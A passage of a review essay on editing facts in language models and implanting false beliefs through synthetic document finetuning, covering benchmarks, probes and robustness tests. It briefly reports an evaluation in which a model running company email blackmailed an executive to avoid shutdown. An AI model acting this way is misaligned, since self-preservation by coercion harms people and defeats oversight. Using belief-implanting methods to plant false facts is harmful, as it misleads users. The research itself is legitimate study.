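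Fine-tuning and MEND scored only 17.8 and 9.6 on Llama-3.1-8B, despite near-perfect efficacy. Fine-tuning made the model favor the new object almost everywhere and lowered its fluency from 97.4 to 63.8 out of 100. MEND left fluency at 80.2, so the model could still hold a conversation. MEND more likely scored low because its edit often didn't take effect when the wording changed, and writing out steps can't help if the model never writes the new fact. MEND had the lowest paraphrase success of the four editors on this model.

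Ye and colleagues conclude that edits generalize better in stronger models. ROME and MEMIT scores rise down the table, but fine-tuning and MEND scores don't rise steadily. The four models also differ in size, age, maker and training, any of which could affect the scores. The ranking of the models is questionable too, because Llama-3.1-8B usually beats Mistral-7B on public benchmarks, and swapping the two would break the pattern for ROME and MEMIT as well. With ROME, the smallest model scored 49.6, and a model 18 times its size scored only 16 points higher. A better test would compare several sizes from one model family and measure how well each unedited model answers the same questions from the original facts, since some failures may occur because the model never knew the other facts a question requires.

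Other results for the same Llama model are much worse. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (May 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues told edited models to think step by step on MQuAKE. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3.1-8B answered 10% of two-hop questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 31%. The test gave no partial credit, and many MQuAKE cases need two edits to hold at once. Recall was also poor, with Llama getting 37% of the individual steps right and Qwen 50%. If the two steps succeeded independently, those rates would give 13% and 25% on the full questions, not far from the actual scores. Most of the failures could therefore come from missing facts rather than from trouble combining them.

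*CaKE*, the editor trained on practice tasks, did far better in this test, scoring 69% on Llama and 88% on Qwen. In Shi's tests, it brought no significant gain on bridge questions answered without written steps. The questions and scoring differ, but the contrast would make sense if the practice tasks mainly help a model recall the new fact, which is most of what it needs when it can write out its reasoning.

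### When the facts are already in the text

Once a model has written "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", it can use the sentence much as if it had been in the prompt. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACK, a benchmark that tests how much having such facts in the prompt helps. It has 500 questions each on Wikidata facts, programming and mathematics. Before the main test, the experimenters ask each model ten times about every fact that a question requires. If the right answer isn't the model's most common one, they count the fact as unknown and add it to the prompt. Unlike MQuAKE's false edits, the added facts are meant to be true, and they give steps toward the answer without stating it.

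Feng and colleagues count an answer as a "holistic pass" only if the final answer is correct and the written reasoning contains every required fact. The table shows the percentage of Wikidata questions that passed when the prompt contained no extra facts, only the facts missing for that question, or the facts missing for all 500 questions.

| Model | No added facts | Facts for this question | Same, longer thinking | Facts for 500 questions | Same, longer thinking |
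|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | – | 14.2 | – |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 51.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 79.6 | 70.8 | 78.2 |

(For GPT-4.1-mini, the "longer thinking" scores come from OpenAI's o4-mini, which Feng and colleagues treat as its counterpart.)

Stating the facts greatly helped the Qwen and GPT models but barely helped Llama-3.2, which is odd because a Qwen model less than a sixth of its size could use them. Adding hundreds of irrelevant facts hurt the Qwen models badly, especially with longer thinking, but hardly affected the GPT models.

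Feng and colleagues emphasize that models can do worse with correct facts than with none, but the clearer drops occurred only with some procedures. When they just added the facts to the end of the question, every drop was within the margin of error. On programming questions, Qwen-3 8B wrote a correct program 40% of the time without added facts and 32% of the time with added facts and longer thinking. On mathematics, Qwen-3 1.7B's holistic score fell from 48% to 7% under the same conditions, yet its share of correct answers rose from 59% to 76%. It may have solved many of the problems without using the listed steps.

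The study identifies two kinds of failure. Sometimes the reasoning leaves out or contradicts a supplied fact, as when a model reads that Lena Hart is Japanese but then treats her as Italian. Depending on the subject area, 8–15% of the required facts were the first to be left out or contradicted. Another 8–32% were left out or contradicted after an earlier mistake, so one mistake often led to errors in later steps.

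In the other failure, the model states every required fact but still gives the wrong answer. For example, it might write that Lena Hart is Japanese and still name the prime minister as head of state. This failure was most common in programming. With longer thinking, o4-mini's reasoning contained all the required facts for 77% of the programming questions, but only 41% had both complete reasoning and a working program. Knowing how each function works doesn't guarantee a correct program, so this failure has more to do with the difficulty of the task than with conflicting knowledge.

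TRACK also tested fine-tuning on the missing facts, which barely changed the Wikidata scores (from 10.3% to 10.4% for Qwen-3 8B). Putting the same facts in the prompt gave 77.7%, so the main difficulty, as in ReCoE, was getting the model with changed weights to write the facts out as premises. The scores don't show whether the model failed to learn the facts or learned them and didn't use them.

### Longer reasoning and the original fact

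Longer output also gives an edited model more chances to contradict the new fact. Li and colleagues measured how often a model states the new fact and then denies it, which they call self-refutation. They asked directly about the edited fact, and also asked the model to describe the subject before choosing between the original answer and the new one. When a failure on either question counted, the self-refutation rate in the two-hop cases was 29% for Llama-3.1-8B edited with AlphaEdit and 31% for Qwen2.5-7B. On direct questions alone, Llama's rate ranged from 4% to 29%, depending on the editor.

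When they then made an unedited Qwen2.5-7B begin its answer with the new fact, it went on to contradict that opening 95.6% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as proof that overwriting isolated facts is inherently flawed, because no editor had damaged this model. I don't think it shows that, because the unedited model still holds the original fact and was given no evidence for the new one, so correcting the opening is sensible. If anything, the much lower rates of contradiction after editing suggest that the edits did more than make the model output "Japan".

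Adding a story to the prompt about how the fact came to change cut the self-refutation rate from 95.6% to 6.6%. The paper's own editing method trains the model to answer as if it had read such a story, somewhat like Gao and colleagues' method. Self-refutation fell to about 6% on both models, and two-hop accuracy with written steps was 67% on Llama and 75% on Qwen. Without the story, the same training gave 15% and 62%.

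High multi-hop accuracy doesn't always come with low self-refutation. *CaKE* had the best two-hop accuracy on Qwen (88%), but the edited model still refuted itself in 29% of cases. A model can use the new fact correctly in multi-step reasoning and still abandon it when a question mentions the original answer.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several editors on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for long reasoning. The table shows its scores beside those of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages, with one edit at a time. "Consequences" covers other names for the subject, reversed relations and further reasoning.

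| Editor | New fact: ordinary model | New fact: reasoning model | Consequences: ordinary model | Consequences: reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| ROME | 80 | 36 | 9 | 18 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 43 | 10 | 9 |
| MEND | 18 | 36 | 12 | 15 |

With ROME and AlphaEdit, the reasoning model gave the new answer only about half as often. On a second set of edits, from Wikidata, its scores were even lower, at 30% and 31%. However, the comparison has a serious confound: the reasoning model could write up to 1,024 tokens, while the ordinary model could write only 50, which left it little room to revise an answer. The gap may come partly from the length of the answers and partly from differences in how the two models were trained. Varying the length of the reasoning in a single edited model would separate these effects.

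With ROME, the reasoning model stated fewer of the new facts but got twice as many of their consequences right. This fits the idea that written reasoning helps a model use the new facts it retains, but 18% accuracy on consequences is still low, and AlphaEdit shows no such gain.

The published reasoning shows how a model can drop the new fact. After an edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, the model first wrote "Dagobert", then immediately expressed doubt and answered Clovis I. Eteocles is a son of Oedipus in Greek myth, so this answer matched neither the new fact nor the original. The edit apparently led the model to treat Eteocles as a figure from Frankish history and look for a more plausible Frankish king. After an edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax", the model treated "Hornax" as the star's name and gave the original answer, Hercules. When asked for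 the name of Kanye West's child, the model started with part of the new name, then began discussing a film role.

Longer reasoning can therefore return a model to the original fact, but Ren and colleagues don't count how often this happens. They scored only whether the new answer was missing, so their results don't separate answers like "Hercules", which reveals the original fact completely, from answers like "Clovis I", which reveals nothing about it.

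Evidence in the input can also override an edit. *CRANE* (2026) tested reasoning models that take images as well as text. When a picture contradicted the new fact, a model could reject the fact in its written reasoning even though the edit had been stored correctly. A test that supplies the expected answer and checks only the probability the model assigns to it misses this, so the study has a judge read the whole chain of reasoning.

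Repeated edits can destroy a model's ability to reason. Ren and colleagues' reasoning model fell from an average of 53% to zero on five mathematics benchmarks after 100 ROME edits, but still scored 53% after 100 AlphaEdit edits.

### From a written premise to a latent one

If the edited model writes that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan and then correctly names the Emperor, that is good evidence that the model can use the new fact as a premise once it has stated it. The final answer alone would be weaker evidence. In TRACK, Llama-3.2 11B answered 34% of the Wikidata questions correctly with the facts in its prompt, but its reasoning contained all the required facts only 13% of the time. Some of the other correct answers were probably coincidences, as can happen when a model relies on an outdated officeholder whose spouse was born in the same place as the current officeholder's spouse.

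A model that writes out a correct chain of steps may still be unable to combine the two facts without writing them out, as Balesni and colleagues found with pairs of newly learned facts. In Ye and colleagues' chats, the replies that gave the final answer first suggest more strongly that the model can do this. But those replies come only from questions that the model got right, and the study doesn't report how often the same model succeeds when it has to answer immediately. An edited model that does well in conversation may therefore still fail in a program that accepts only a single word or number, where it can't write the intermediate answer "Japan" first.

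## Implanted facts in practical tasks and under challenge

Most tests of editing use questions with one right answer. In ordinary use, people also ask models to write code, plan budgets or give advice, and a fact affects the response only if the model brings it in without being asked. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model uses implanted facts in such tasks and whether it keeps to them when someone argues against them. They implanted 24 false facts, sorted by plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time.

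| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The Assad government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

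Each fact came with a story of several paragraphs about a world in which it is true. Slocum and colleagues implanted the fact in three ways. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the story into single-sentence edits. For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed specific documents of each type, then wrote and revised them. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a marker at the start of each generated document made Llama less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

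### Using a fact without being asked for it

One egregious story says that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Three tests check whether the model uses this:

1. A practical task, such as writing the software for a smart oven.
2. A causal consequence, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
3. A rough numerical estimate, such as a bakery's yearly budget for equipment maintenance. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the temperature should affect the figure.

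Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response fit the false world or the real one, and the researchers dropped the responses it labelled ambiguous.

Models given a fact through prompting or SDF usually acted on it in practical tasks, except when it was egregious, and also used it in the two more indirect tests. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly answered as if they had not been edited. Scores for events after the training cutoff are hard to interpret because the unedited model often gave the "false" answer too. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of Assad, so the false version, in which the event never happened, was more likely given only the earlier training data.

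The probability that the unedited model assigned to a false statement predicted how well SDF would implant it, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. Less plausible facts also needed more documents. For most facts, the new answers appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but results for the egregious facts kept improving beyond that.

### Recall or inference

Bridge questions keep the answer out of the edit, but SDF doesn't guarantee this, because the stories include implications of the fact and the 40,000 documents elaborate on them. In the published story for one subtle fact, for example, traders unconsciously favor prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. An invented Dr. Elena Marconi discovered the effect in 2018, trading firms now build it into their algorithms, and one hedge fund improved its predictions by 23% as a result.

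The practical task is to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm. In the story, trading firms already do this by modelling the Fibonacci effect, so a model that proposes it may only be repeating the story. The task also includes the detail that human traders cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which is a strong hint.

The causal question is whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The story doesn't mention degrees, so recommending the courses goes a little beyond it. But most of the SDF model's answer repeats the story, including Marconi, the hedge fund and the 23%.

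The estimate is the least convincing of the three. The models had to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million and cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for demand, but no number in its calculation depended on the effect. The prompted model mentioned the effect and estimated $23.0 million. The AlphaEdit model estimated $23.4 million without mentioning the effect.

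The scoring rules also favor recitation. In the estimates, a response counts for the false world only if it states specific false details, such as the 450 °F. If a model correctly budgeted more for maintenance but didn't name a temperature, its response would be labeled "ambiguous" and dropped from the score. In the causal test, a response that omits the false details normally counts for the real world. The tests therefore measure whether implanted details appear in relevant work. Many edited models fail even this, but a model can pass without deriving anything new.

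Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions had produced them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were rewordings of the story. Models trained on these rewordings answered direct questions about as well as the others but did much worse on the tests of use, and scores on those tests rose as the documents became more varied. The same gap between restating a fact and using it appears after ordinary edits, and here it can't be due to missing details, because the rewordings contained the whole story.

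Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge. That may be right, but varied documents also state more of the fact's consequences in advance and link it to more kinds of task. If the generator wrote a maintenance manual for bakery ovens, for example, the question about maintenance budgets would partly test memory. One way to check would be to retrain the model without any documents about equipment and costs, then ask the question again.

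### A poor fit for AlphaEdit

The comparison is weaker evidence about AlphaEdit than its scores suggest, because the method needs a short, clearly named subject. The stories yielded sentences such as one stating that the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow 52% to 48%. If the edit keeps all of that context, the internal state it relies on reflects the whole phrase as well as the subject, but if it shortens the sentence to "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. Slocum and colleagues describe this trade-off as their main difficulty, and writing more versions of each sentence didn't consistently help.

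The tests also put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Its edit is tied to a particular phrase, which a request for oven software may never contain. It did well on Shi's bridge questions, which named the edited subject. The results still show that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a story, but to compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to give each one the same one-sentence fact and the same practical tasks.

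### Holding up under challenge

Prompting and SDF gave clearly different results when the implanted fact was challenged. In one test, the system prompt began "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructed the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

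SDF models mostly kept to their implanted facts, except for some egregious ones, while prompted models often gave theirs up. One implanted fact was that Kansas voters had passed an abortion amendment, which they actually rejected. When told that it had learned something false, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the real result.

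The debate was a fairly mild challenge. In the published conversation about Kansas, Claude attacks the story as implausible but never tells the SDF model that the amendment lost. SDF models gave up the implanted fact much more often when given stronger evidence, a full account of the truth returned by a simulated web search. Unedited models shifted about as far toward the false account when the search returned that instead, so this mainly shows that models defer to detailed evidence in their context. Even so, an SDF model that can search the web may soon stop acting on the implanted fact.

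When the implanted fact was egregiously false, the original fact sometimes remained easy to recover. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Someone who looked only at the physics answers would have concluded that the model had lost the inverse-square law.

Challenges also help to show whether a model is only pretending to believe a fact. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a partial replication of earlier SDF work, added a control that used a system prompt to tell an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four of the earlier work's main measures, so those measures can't distinguish belief from role-play. It still scored close to 100% after two additions to the prompt meant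 to expose the pretense.

Slocum and colleagues found that a similar instruction to pretend stopped working once the model also had to scrutinize its reasoning. They then set up situations in which acting on the false fact would cause real harm. The model told to pretend often returned to the truth, while SDF models kept to the false version of subtle facts and past events much more often. These situations provide better evidence than any direct question, because training to avoid harm works against pretending.

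Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions with what it knew. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response it acknowledged that 350 °F is the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450 °F. By contrast, Ren and colleagues saw a reasoning model drop many facts written by ROME, though their model and facts were different. One possible reason is that SDF supplies supporting detail, so a model that reasons about the fact finds arguments for it. Beyond 1,200 tokens Qwen mostly repeated itself, so the experiment can't show how a model that used longer reasoning well would behave.

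### What probes detect

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. To build one kind, an experimenter averages the states for true statements (μ_T) and for false ones (μ_F), and then scores a new state *a* as

p = σ(wᵀa), with w = μ_T − μ_F

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the state looks like those of true statements.

Slocum and colleagues trained a related probe on ordinary facts and applied it to the implanted ones. Whether the facts were implanted by prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the original as false, except for the most egregious facts. Since prompted models abandon the same facts when challenged, passing this test doesn't show that a belief will last.

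A stricter test gave the probe examples of implanted facts to learn from. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. This probe caught most of the false facts, but it missed all five false events set after the end of the model's training data and three of the five set before it. The misses on later events are weak evidence, because a model that never learned what really happened has nothing to contradict the false version. The three earlier misses are more informative, since those false versions contradicted the training data.

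Even when the probe flags an implanted fact, the model may still believe it. The generated documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features related to how normal or unusual something is. When asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, SDF models often named the implanted fact, probably for the same reason.

### Whether neighboring beliefs move

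If SDF makes a model integrate a fact, related statements that no document states explicitly should also become more believable to the model. A small experiment tested this with probes on Llama 3 models of three and eight billion parameters. It covered three false facts, each with generated documents and 20 related statements that did not simply restate the fact. One false fact was that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, and a related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. The table shows the average change in the probe's score after training.

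| Implanted fact | 3B: the fact | 3B: related statements | 8B: the fact | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model's related beliefs all changed in the expected direction, but its unrelated beliefs changed as well. The larger model's unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, and only the arithmetic fact clearly affected related beliefs. The dwarf planet is a poor test because both models already rated its discovery as likely. The cake result for the larger model is more informative, since belief in the fact rose by 0.38 while belief in the related statements didn't change.

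This doesn't contradict the finding by Slocum and colleagues that SDF works as well or better in larger models. That finding comes from questions about the fact itself, and a larger model could learn the fact better without generalizing further from it. But the probe results raise the possibility that some of the success on practical tasks comes from documents that covered the same material.

SDF also made it harder for the probe to separate true statements from false ones in general. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogues left the gap at 0.88, but training on mathematical reasoning lowered it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause.

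### Facts a model has never trained on

The clearest way to rule out recall is to test facts for which no training documents exist. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, came close to this. SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts, and they wanted one model that would accept any fact placed in a labelled slot in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, placing the relevant fact in the slot before each document, and then put new facts in the slot. For comparison, they trained 25 ordinary SDF models on one fact each.

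A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. The unedited model scored near zero on the tests of whether it used the fact, because it almost always named the prompt as the source. The trained model came close to ordinary SDF on causal questions and estimates, except for events after the end of its training data. It did worse on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt far more often. On simple questions, the score rose from 9% without training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

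Some of the test questions require inference. When the slot contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model had to work out the company's age, and it answered 28 years, taking the current year to be 2023. No document about a 1995 founding had given it that answer. Other questions are easier, such as a task that asks for a trivia question about which film stock gave *The Godfather* its sepia tone, when the fact in the slot names the film stock. Because the fact is always in the prompt, even the harder questions show only that a model can reason from text it is given, not that SDF lets it reason from a fact stored in its weights. Reasoning from text in the prompt was already the easier case in experiments by Balesni and colleagues.

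When challenged, the trained model held to the false fact more often than the unedited model but less often than a model trained with ordinary SDF. In one set of conversations, it still asserted the false fact after two objections 47% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the unedited model. A further round of training that penalized any mention of the prompt raised this to 55%. That training rewards the same behavior the main score measures, so Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model with a refined version of the logit lens. When the unedited model had just read a false fact, its ten top-ranked words included an average of 0.53 words like "false" or "wrong". In the trained model the average was 0.01, about the same as for a true fact.

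This doesn't show whether the model takes the fact to be true. Training also reduced these words for false statements placed outside the slot, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may have weakened the model's internal signs of falsehood in general. Before the extra round of training, a fact's score on this measure didn't predict whether the model would keep it.

Ordinary SDF had a similar side effect. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real, including some the researchers had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite. The unedited model gave the invented things a 1% chance of being real, the model with the slot 12%, and the ordinary SDF models 34%. All the models gave real things about a 95% chance. This fits the probe experiment, and it matters for preservation because each ordinary SDF model had learned only one false fact.

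### When answers change but behavior doesn't

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a result that seems to conflict with the success of SDF on practical tasks. It used SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behavior on practical tasks stayed the same. In a second experiment, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations did change their behavior on a practical task that measured gender bias.

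*Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes the same problem at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, where models recalled implanted facts well when asked but ignored them in later tests. The researchers had more success after dropping the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages, both of which Slocum and colleagues had used to stop the fact from coming up too often. Writing documents closer to the test also helped. If the test was to rewrite a program in TypeScript, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect, while one about what regulators require in TypeScript programs could work. Putting the test's own prompts in front of the training documents worked best, but it badly damaged some models as chat assistants.

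Differences between the tasks and the training documents could therefore explain much of the clash. Slocum's trading task involves the same activity as the story, and its wording points to the fact. A model trained on documents about factory farming gets fewer cues if the later task never raises the subject. On this account, a fact implanted by SDF becomes less available as situations differ more from those the documents describe. Varied documents would then help largely by covering more situations.

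The format of the training text may be another factor, but it is unlikely to account for the difference alone. In experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, *From Style to Facts* (2025) found that knowledge generalized much better from questions and answers than from articles. But Slocum and colleagues got about the same results from generated conversations as from documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, and worse results when it trained only on the assistant's replies.

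The facts also differed in content. A programmer can put the 450 °F claim directly into the oven software, but a fact about factory farming doesn't determine what a model should do unless the model also has a preference about the outcome. Political conversations express such preferences directly. Sutradhar and Roger saw a hint of this in a test in which a model running a company's email could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With no stated goal, their 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 runs. The number rose to 23 when the system prompt gave it the goal of putting business results before ethics, but only to 14 when the slot stated the same goal as a fact about the assistant. The samples are small, and this larger model usually cited the slot instead of treating the slot's contents as its own knowledge, so the test can't show how it would have acted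 on a fact it had fully accepted.
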